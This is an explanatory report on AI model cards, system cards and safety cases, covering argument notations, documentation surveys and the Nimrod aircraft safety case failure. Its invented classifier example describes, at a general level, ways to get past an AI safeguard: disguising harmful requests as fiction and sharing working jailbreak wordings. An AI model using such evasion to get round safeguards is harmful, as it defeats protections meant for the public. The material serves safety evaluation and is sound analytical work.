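# Safety claims and supporting evidence in AI model documentation

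## Describing a countermeasure and arguing that it works

Companies that release AI models usually publish documentation, which covers what the model is for, how it scored in tests, where it fails, and which countermeasures the developer took. A countermeasure is anything that prevents or reduces a harm. Examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and using a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to block some requests before they reach the model.

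Developers can write about a countermeasure in two ways. In descriptive reporting, they list what they built and what they measured. In argument-style documentation, they state a safety claim, give evidence for it, and explain why that evidence is enough. Descriptive reporting came first in machine learning, starting with a document of one or two pages.

### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a short record, which they called a model card. Their worry was that people were using models in settings the models did not suit, with no means of finding out beforehand. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, for example, but only after the products were already in use. A model card would let a buyer see such gaps before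 choosing. It has nine sections:

- model details: who built the model, when, which version, under what licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary
- metrics, and why the developer chose them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
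- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

In a model card, a countermeasure belongs under ethical considerations. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists that section's prompts as data, human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and use cases. The subject of this report therefore gets one of five prompts in one of nine sections. That was reasonable at the time, since the two sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments, and a smile detector needs little protection against misuse. Mitchell and colleagues also let developers adapt the sections to the model, and in practice developers vary widely in how much they fill in.

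Chat models made the short card look cramped. A user of such a product deals with a model plus the filters, account checks and monitoring around it, and many of the countermeasures sit in those outer layers. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, describe how the large developers moved to system cards, which cover the surrounding system as well as the model. The documents also grew. OpenAI's cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 took one page each, its GPT-4 and GPT-5 cards take about 60, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 passes 200. (The growth is not steady: the card for GPT-5.1 has five pages.)

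Making a system card longer does not by itself change the kind of writing in it. Khuu and colleagues read the claims in system cards as describing an effort against some threat and then an outcome. In their example, which concerns leaks of personal information, the effort is better data filtering and the outcome is that the new model does better than earlier ones. A reader can learn from this that the new model improved, but a comparison with earlier models cannot show whether it improved enough.

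### Claim, evidence and the reason between them

An invented example makes the gap easier to see. Suppose the system card for a chat model contains this entry:

> The developer added a classifier that blocks requests for help with making explosives. In testing, the classifier missed none of 300 harmful requests.

No real card is behind this; the product, the classifier and the figures are all fictional. But the form is ordinary enough.

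*The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, offers a way to analyse such an entry. It sets out a layout for practical arguments, the sort people make in court or over a decision, as opposed to proofs. The main parts are a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant that justifies the step from the grounds to the claim. In Toulmin's stock example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the ground is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Toulmin added three optional parts: backing, which supports the warrant (here, the nationality statutes); a qualifier, such as "presumably"; and a rebuttal, which names the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

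The invented entry consists of grounds and nothing else. The reader has to supply the claim, and different readers will supply different ones. A trusting reader may conclude that the product will not help anybody build a bomb. A more careful one may conclude only that the classifier is not broken. The developer has committed to neither, so neither reader can hold the developer to anything. The missing warrant is harder to notice. Something has to connect 300 test requests to the requests that will arrive next month, and the entry is silent about what that is. (It is also silent about harmless requests: a classifier that blocked every single message would miss none of the 300 either.)

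In safety engineering, a claim is a statement about a system that can be true or false and that the reader is meant to accept. Evidence is a test result, record or other artefact offered to support the claim. The argument is the stated reason why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim, and is similar to Toulmin's warrant. Some engineers also use "argument" for the entire chain of claims, and the two senses are easy to confuse because both appear in the same literature.

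A defeater, a term related to Toulmin's rebuttal, is a possible fact that, if true, would make a claim false or its support inadequate. For example, if Harry has given up his nationality, the claim that he is British is false. If someone forged his birth certificate, he may still be British, but the certificate is no longer evidence that he is.

### Three ways to draw an argument

Engineers often put such arguments into diagrams, because in a long text it is hard to see which statement rests on which. Researchers at the University of York developed one notation for this, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a claim is called a goal, a piece of evidence is called a solution, and a strategy shows how a goal is divided into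 the smaller goals beneath it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses GSN for advanced AI, with rectangles for goals and parallelograms for strategies. It starts from the claim that a developer's AI systems will not cause a catastrophe and divides this into more concrete claims, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) will not leave the server.

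An author can build a GSN diagram from the top down or from the evidence up. Working from the evidence up suits anyone who wants to turn an existing card into an argument. SCSC's steps are to collect the relevant evidence, write down the goal that each item establishes directly, and only then add higher goals. For the invented classifier, the direct goal is that it caught all 300 requests in the test set. The higher goal, which is the one people care about, is that it catches nearly all such requests in use. Inferring the higher goal from the direct one is the sort of jump that the standard lists among common errors as "leaps of faith".

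GSN also has elements for context, assumptions and justifications. These are useful, but they can hide gaps in an argument. SCSC's mapping between GSN and a shared data format for such diagrams turns an assumption into a claim with the status "assumed" and a justification into one with the status "axiomatic". In both cases, the author may make a statement that the argument relies on heavily without supporting it. If the statement is open to doubt, it should probably be a goal with its own evidence.

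*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) to a hypothetical AI research assistant whose training consists of two AI systems arguing over an answer before a judge. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they call the work a sketch because some of the techniques do not exist yet. They number claims with a C, evidence with an E, and defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, with a D. One claim is that the human judgement behind the training has only limited systematic error. The evidence would be trial debates, which in mathematics the developer could check against known answers. This evidence has three defeaters: nobody knows how small the error must be, results from mathematics may not carry over to fields without checkable answers, and the judges may share unnoticed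 biases.

Some evidence boxes elsewhere in the diagram are empty, including one under a claim about the main way training could fail. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues admit that this claim is mostly a hunch. Publishing a diagram with visible gaps takes more nerve than writing ordinary prose, where a writer can leave out a missing test without anyone noticing.

The simplest of these notations is the justification diagram, which Thomas Polacsek introduced in 2016 as a more general alternative to notations made for safety. It derives from Toulmin's model and has three elements: conclusion, strategy and evidence. In an example from Khuu and colleagues, the strategy "benchmarking model biases" supports the conclusion that OpenAI's GPT-5 is fair. That strategy depends on the model's result on BBQ, a set of test questions about social bias.

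| Role in the argument | Toulmin | GSN | CAE | Justification diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader should accept | claim | goal | claim | conclusion |
| What connects it to its support | warrant | strategy, sometimes with a justification | argument | strategy |
| What it rests on | grounds | solution | evidence | evidence |
| What could overturn it | rebuttal | counter-argument (an extension in the 2021 standard) | defeater | no element of its own |

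The second row of the table makes the notations look more alike than they are. A strategy often names a method without giving the warrant, the reason the method supports the claim. "Benchmarking model biases" describes what OpenAI did but does not explain why a good BBQ score would mean a model is fair, and according to Khuu and colleagues the card never defines fairness. None of the notations can force an author to supply the warrant, but a diagram shows where it should be, so a reviewer knows what to question.

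### Safety cases

When a developer does this for a whole system, the result is a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The paper dates the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after accidents at King's Cross and Clapham. Each time, regulators moved from detailed rules towards setting goals, and the operator, who knew the plant better, had to show how it met them. Critics object that nobody has good evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

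Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to the most capable general-purpose models and name four components.

- Objectives define "safe enough". Their illustration is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million.
- Arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain which evidence supports each.
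- Evidence includes test reports, expert consultations and the findings of red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), along with an account of how the developer produced them.
- Scope fixes the conditions under which the case holds: which system, which safeguards, who has access, for how long, and which changes would call for a new case.

Much of a good system card could be reused as the evidence and scope of a safety case. The main difference is the objective, which must concern an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available techniques" cannot serve as the conclusion, even if it is true. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe. A reviewer then checks whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports those claims.

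Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably already make an implicit argument from inability, which holds that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if somebody wants it to. Clymer and colleagues distinguish this from arguments from control (the model could cause harm, but measures around it prevent that), trustworthiness (it could, but reliably behaves well) and deference (credible AI advisers judge it to be safe). A classifier placed between users and a knowledgeable model supports an argument from control, so tests of it have to assume that some users will try their best available strategy to get past it.

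### The invented classifier, with an argument

The fictional entry about explosives could then look like this:

- Claim: within the scope below, the classifier misses at most 1 in 100 requests for help with making explosives.
- Scope: English text requests through the public chat product, with the release version of the classifier and the model, for six months or until the developer changes either.
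- Evidence: outside specialists wrote 300 such requests, which the classifier's builders had never seen. The classifier caught all 300.
- Argument: if the classifier missed more than 1 in 100, a clean run of 300 would occur less than 5% of the time. The specialists modelled their requests on ones that real users had sent.
- Defeater: people who want to get past the classifier may word their requests in ways that the specialists did not try.

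The scope limits the claim to one version of the model as well as the classifier, for the same reason that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests arguing that one system is safe given a certain configuration of another. A new model might understand coded requests that the old one could not, and the same classifier would then need to catch those requests too.

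The figure of 1 in 100 comes from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier misses any one harmful request, and suppose that the requests are independent of each other. The chance of missing none out of $n$ is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean run at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

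$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier misses none of 300 harmful requests, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at 3/300, or 1%. The exact calculation gives 0.99%. The 95% means that if the true miss rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no misses. It is not the probability that the true miss rate is below the bound.

A perfect score on 300 requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that misses 1 request in 200 would still get a perfect score about 22% of the time. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, the developer would need roughly 3,000 requests without a miss, and for 1 in 10,000, roughly 30,000. Even a low miss rate can let many requests through. If 50,000 such requests arrive in a year, a miss rate of 1% lets 500 through. How much harm those 500 could do depends on whether the model's answers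 would help the people asking, and on what other safeguards are in place. A full safety case would need separate claims about each of these before it could support an objective stated as a number of deaths.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the specialists wrote 30 distinct requests and reworded each ten times, and the classifier treats all ten wordings alike, the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound rises to about 10%.

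The assumption that real requests resemble the test set matters even more, and more testing of the same kind cannot check it. Suppose that one real request in twenty is disguised as a scene from a novel, and that the classifier misses half of those. The true miss rate is then at least 2.5%, but a test set without such requests will not reveal this, whether it holds 300 requests or 30,000. Clymer and colleagues use the term distribution shift for the general problem of a system meeting conditions in use that differ from those of the test. They give a similar example, in which evaluators may put less effort into getting around a safeguard than all users together will. They also warn that some inputs may be too rare to appear in a test but common enough to appear in deployment.

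The rule of three also assumes that the miss rate $p$ is fixed, but people trying to get past a classifier can learn. Once somebody finds a wording that works and posts it on a forum, the miss rate among those who copy it rises to nearly 100%, and the average measured before the post no longer predicts how often the classifier will miss.

Once the defeater is written down, the developer can have a red team attack the classifier and add the results to the evidence. It can also narrow the claim to people who don't try to disguise what they want, a much smaller claim that 300 requests can perhaps support. Or it can leave the defeater unanswered and let the reader judge. The descriptive entry had the same weakness, but nobody had to respond to it.

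Buhl and colleagues recommend that a developer whose safety case relies on a safeguard's success rate keep tracking that rate after deployment, and revise the case when, for instance, a new jailbreak (an input that gets round the safeguards) appears. For the invented classifier, this would mean sampling the messages it let through and counting the harmful ones. These are hard to find because the classifier failed to recognise them, so the developer would need human readers or a second, different detector. The stated claim of 1 in 100 would at least give the developer a number to compare the count with.

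## Descriptive model cards and how fully they are completed

The largest public collection of model cards is on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists upload models for others to download. The site offers a card template, but filling it in is voluntary for most uploaders, and few of the many who write a card complete it.

### Which sections developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the 74,970 model repositories (folders holding a model's files) on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) contained a model card, and they accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

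Liang and colleagues used a program to search the cards for keywords typical of each section, such as "CO2" and its variants for environmental impact. This method can cover 32,111 documents, but it detects only whether a section is present, so a limitations section that reads "may contain biases" counts the same as one that runs to two careful pages.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
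|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average card had 191 words, and the average among the 100 most downloaded had 521. Even among those 100, only one card in five had every recommended section, according to the journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024).

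Effort probably explains part of the pattern. Developers already have the training settings and can copy them into the card, but they have to look for limitations. When Hugging Face asked its users, they named limitations and intended uses as the hardest sections to write. Environmental impact sections also fit this explanation. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained text matching the template of a model-building tool that wrote the section automatically. A person seems to have written the section in the other 97.

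None of the seven sections in the search was about countermeasures, so the closest evidence comes from the limitations sections. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic. The main topics were limits of the data (in 30.1% of the sections), limits of the model (27.2%) and disclaimers (11.6%), such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections had a disclaimer. A disclaimer is a caution to users and doesn't describe what the developer did to make the model safer.

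In the evaluation sections, developers tended to report one overall score for an entire test set. Such a score can hide the gaps in performance between groups that the model card was meant to expose.

Over time, developers filled in the training section more often and the limitations section less often. Liang and colleagues interpret the decline as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. They may be right, but the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, and the journal version shows that organisations complete their cards more fully than individuals do. If most of the new developers were individuals, the average completion rate for the limitations section would have fallen even if no developer changed its habits.

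### An experiment on downloads

Popular models have longer cards, but this doesn't show that good cards attract users, because a well-funded laboratory may have both a popular model and the staff to document it. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. They used 92 similar models, whose cards they left unchanged, as controls.

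The comparison used a method called difference-in-differences:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 P_t + \beta_3 T_i P_t$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the weekly downloads of model $i$, divided by that model's average before the upload. $T_i$ is 1 for models that got a new card and 0 for controls, and $P_t$ is 1 after the upload and 0 before. The coefficient $\beta_2$ captures any change the controls also went through, such as a seasonal dip. The estimated effect is $\beta_3$, the extra change in the models with new cards.

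In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. In the first batch, the cards made no visible difference, with downloads rising by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, fell within three weeks of both uploads and should also have reduced downloads of the control models. With groups of only 26 and 16 models and an effect in just one of them, the experiment is weak evidence that model cards increase downloads. In the journal version, the experiment has moved to the supplementary figures and the abstract no longer mentions it.

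A reliable effect would still only concern popularity. The 42 models were exactly as safe with their new cards as without them.

### Safety measures in later surveys

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared company model cards, cards on GitHub, cards on Hugging Face, and GitHub projects without a card. Fewer than 10% of the models' documents explained how the developers had mitigated ethical problems. Company cards were more complete than those on Hugging Face and usually raised some ethical consideration, but often too vaguely for a reader to examine the problem.

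Newer surveys of Hugging Face cover more models and find similar results. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that García-Barceló and colleagues (2026) examined 61,665 cards and found an ethics section in 16.8% of them. Recurring topics included responsible use, bias and fairness, and risk and safety.

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) used data from June 2024 on 456,545 models that were ready for use. Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of these and risks for 2.2%. In 2022, about 7% of all repositories had a limitations section and about 7% had an evaluation section. The higher 2022 figure of 17.4% for limitations sections counts only models with a card. Evaluation seems to have become more common since then and risk documentation less common, but the comparison is rough because "limitations" and "risks" are different categories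 and the two studies selected models differently.

Chakraborti and colleagues also asked which developers document risks. Among 7,902 open-source models with enough information to analyse, those with a documented evaluation were much more likely to have documented risks too. But among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's language model leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to performance incentives. Documenting a weakness doesn't raise a model's leaderboard score, and the developer may lose users by doing it.

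*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) derived 43 requirements for model documentation from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks, then checked ten real model cards against them. Of the 26 guidelines, 17 call for developers to explain their safety measures and 16 call for them to explain their security measures against outside threats. Only one of the ten cards explained safety measures, and none explained security measures. But six assessed the risks of using the model, and four advised users on how to reduce those risks themselves.

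Ten cards is a small sample, but it probably makes documentation look better than it usually is, since five came from a pool that earlier studies had praised and the other five from models then trending on Hugging Face. A missing safety measure is also not always a fault. One of the ten models labels English sentences as positive or negative, and there is no obvious safeguard for its developer to describe.

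Mehraj, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample of popular models in *AI Model Cards*. In April 2025 they read 90 cards: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle (a data science site owned by Google), and 10 each from Nvidia's and Google's own catalogues. Of these cards, 85 had basic details of the model, 38 mentioned limitations, 13 had something on safety and 7 had something on security. The other five cards were essentially empty, though they belonged to some of the most downloaded or best-liked models on Hugging Face. Nvidia's cards were the most complete. They have a standard heading for safety and security together, and developers seem to write something under such a heading when their company puts it in every card.

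None of these counts includes what developers disclosed elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters for 26 models that write code, using 20 topics on the ethics of how a model is made, such as consent, fair wages and energy use. For each topic, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions about the evidence in a document and had to quote a passage for every yes. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone, and 2.82 when Xu and colleagues also followed the cards' references to papers, dataset pages and other documents. The wider search also reversed the trend between releases. Among the large changes, the cards alone showed worse disclosure in the newer model in 14 cases and better disclosure in 7, while the full set of documents showed worse disclosure in 7 and better in 16.

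A blank section in a model card is only weak evidence that the developer disclosed nothing, since the information may be in another document. Searching for it can lead to mistakes, because developers often write one paper for a whole family of models. Xu and colleagues found cases where following a reference linked evidence to the wrong model or version. This could be serious for a safety measure, since the tests in the paper may concern a model with different safeguards.

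Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the result. The original card may then describe safety training that no longer works. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which analyses 500 Hugging Face cards, lists a model's ancestry and the origin of its safety training among the gaps in existing rules. It proposes combining the card with an acceptable use policy and a licence.

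### The largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, is the closest thing to a regular survey of the companies behind the best-known models. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*) averaged 40 points out of 100, a significant drop from the year before. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, among the lowest results in the Index's history. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they took against those risks.

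According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted a report on their main model for the Index, and the Index team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The scores therefore reflect more than what companies had already published. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest. The gap was widest for what goes into building a model, where the four business suppliers received around five times as many points, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Corporate customers may ask about this before they buy, though the Index does not test whether they do.

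A transparency score also measures only disclosure. In principle, a company could gain points for fully reporting its countermeasures even if the report showed that they fail.

The Index's average is low even though the large developers' cards have grown much longer. Word counts measure that length better than page counts, which depend on layout. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards from large developers, totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which is roughly 160 times the average Hugging Face card of 2022 and takes about two hours to read. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index by the same group. That is shorter than the average system card, so other developers,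 probably Anthropic above all, account for much of that average.

Such cards are now common among the large developers. The Free Systems index has 28 of them from nine companies, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. xAI joined late: Campsie and colleagues describe the card for Grok 4.6, of August 2026, as the first extensive one for any Grok model. (The Index's 14 points were for Grok 3.)

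The original model card was short, but later, longer cards are hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some consist mostly of capability tests, while others give far more room to safety tests or the decision to release. Some report dozens of measurements and others only a handful. Even when two developers use the same test, their scores may not be comparable, because they may run different subsets of it, give the model different tools or let it reason for longer. To make comparison easier, Campsie and colleagues condensed each card into a Pokémon-style trading card with a few figures and a short summary.

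### What description does well

One advantage of descriptive model cards is that readers can compare them, provided that developers share a format. If every card lists training data under one heading and error rates under another, a buyer can compare two cards without accepting either developer's view of what matters. Liang and colleagues could survey 32,111 cards only because so many used similar headings. The large developers have mostly lost this advantage because each chooses its own tests and layout, but they could presumably recover some of it by agreeing on a common core of both.

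Describing a model also takes little time. At 40 minutes each, cards for the 42,859 repositories that had none in 2022 would have taken about 28,600 hours to write, which is very little when divided among thousands of uploaders. The 40 minutes cover only the writing, so a developer who wants to report a new test still has to run it. Software can fill in some fields with almost no effort, as it did for carbon emissions. It cannot as easily explain why a safeguard is good enough, because somebody first has to decide what that means for the particular model.

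Completing a model card may also benefit the developer. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) draws on 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings to identify four ways documentation could improve how organisations govern AI. These include informing people about responsible use, helping them work together on risks, and prompting developers to think about ethics. A plain description can do all of these to some degree. For example, a developer who reaches an empty "limitations" field may realise that nobody has checked for limitations.

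A description serves readers whose questions the developer did not foresee, and this is the advantage an argument can least easily match. One card in Liang and colleagues' collection warns that the model may ignore whatever comes after the first 1,024 tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of a word). The developer probably saw this as a technical detail, but it would rule the model out for a law firm that wants summaries of long contracts. An author arguing for a particular safety claim would have little reason to include the warning.

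Xu and colleagues found a similar example. Hugging Face's template has a field for carbon emissions, but it was missing from all 26 cards they studied. However, the technical paper for one of the models, OLMo 2 7B, reports that training used 131 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused emissions equivalent to about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Xu and colleagues could use these figures in an audit of ethical sourcing because the developers had recorded them, whatever their reason.

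## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and the criticism of safety arguments

Safety arguments can fail as badly as descriptions do. One well-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) compiled it between 2001 and 2005. In 2006, a fire destroyed one of the aircraft. The safety case had listed the hazard, but nobody had properly assessed it.

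### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after refuelling in mid-air. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the wider causes, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct. Engineers had created this danger in stages by fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding more hot ducting in about 1979, and installing permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

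A safety case was supposed to find such dangers, and the MOD had required one for military aircraft since September 2002. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought that a competent one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the MOD's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

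BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written little more than a vague recommendation to do further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, a hot duct had ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning.

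Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it came from younger aircraft without the permanent refuelling equipment, one of the features that made the fire possible. The equipment had been in place for only about half of the 30 years, and the armed forces had begun to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

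### Which errors came from the form

Many of the errors would have ruined any kind of document. BAE Systems withheld the extent of the unfinished work, and its customer and the independent adviser failed to read what they were approving. The paperwork did mark the hazards with unfinished work as open, so a careful reader could presumably have counted them.

The organisation around these people made such errors more likely. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. An airworthiness team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its usual activity with far fewer people. Those who discussed the team's report dismissed the concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave found that the savings programme later distracted the project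 team's leaders from the safety case. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

Other errors had more to do with form. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists a dozen common shortcomings of military safety cases. One is arguing that a platform is safe instead of asking how its hazards might make it unsafe. He also warns about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams that start from the goal to be proved. If that goal is "the aircraft is safe", the diagram states the conclusion before anyone has looked at the evidence.

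A diagram can also make an argument look more complete than it is. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about boxes that read "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log. If BAE Systems had used such a box, the claim in it would have been false, but readers would have had to open the log to find out.

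Length causes a similar problem. Haddon-Cave complains of safety cases that cover trivial hazards in as much detail as catastrophic ones, and of consultants who pad documents to justify their invoices. People who knew the aircraft well might have seen past the padding, but very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew that the Nimrod safety case existed.

The same problems had already appeared in the rail industry. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that railway operators relied on consultants, wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy regulations, and faced audits that checked paperwork instead of actual conditions. Because different people in a different industry made similar mistakes, it is hard to blame the Nimrod failures entirely on a few careless individuals. But both inquiries followed accidents, and nobody holds an inquiry when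 a safety case prevents one, so these two inquiries cannot show how often safety cases fail.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because the name "safety case" assumes what the author is supposed to find out. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly suggested changing the claim itself, so that an author argues that the risks are controlled, since no system is absolutely safe.

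The MOD kept the name "safety case". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* tells those responsible for military aircraft how to write one. It also acknowledges that, all too often, an aircraft's safety case is only a store of evidence, with no coherent argument linking the evidence to the claim. The missing argument is often the problem in AI developers' system cards too.

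### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term only for an argument that a system is safe. Her main objection to such arguments is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of that belief. A person whose task is to show that a system is safe seems especially exposed to this bias.

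The invented explosives classifier shows how this could happen without any dishonesty. An engineer who has to show that the classifier works writes 300 ordinary requests, sees it catch them all, and stops, probably without discovering its weakness. An engineer who has to break it would keep going, might try disguising a request as a scene from a novel, and would be likely to find the weakness.

Leveson (2014) summarised her case in *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She also thought it impractical to expect regulators to have the expertise to review safety cases. Her alternative is prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator sets specific requirements based on past experience. She argued that confirmation bias does not arise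 when a company has to follow a set process, because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator.

The Nimrod case partly supports her view. If a rule had required fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot duct, an inspector could have found the problem without reading any argument. But few processes consist only of such rules. The project team was also following a process when it classified H73 as "Tolerable", and that step required judgement. Regulators also tend to write prescriptive rules after accidents. According to the Military Aviation Authority, British workplace rules before 1974 developed this way, and regulators could not realistically keep them up to date with technology. AI regulators would have an even shorter history to draw on.

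Leveson has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement and notes that it attracted attention in the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On its own, the comparison is weak evidence about safety cases, because drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules and governments tend to require safety cases from dangerous industries. Accident rates in one industry before and after it adopted safety cases would be better evidence, although other changes in the same years could also affect those rates.

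Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also point out that the effectiveness and value for money of most safety activities remain open questions. A regulator who replaced safety cases with prescriptive rules might therefore be exchanging one poorly tested method for another.

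### Challenge, defeaters and confidence

Independent review is the obvious response to a biased author. One participant's summary of the main points of the *NYTimes* discussion included the view that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. The participant thought that the opinions expressed on this did not contradict each other. Kelly similarly argues that one person needs the skills to build the argument and another needs the skills to attack it, and that organisations too often lack someone who can attack it.

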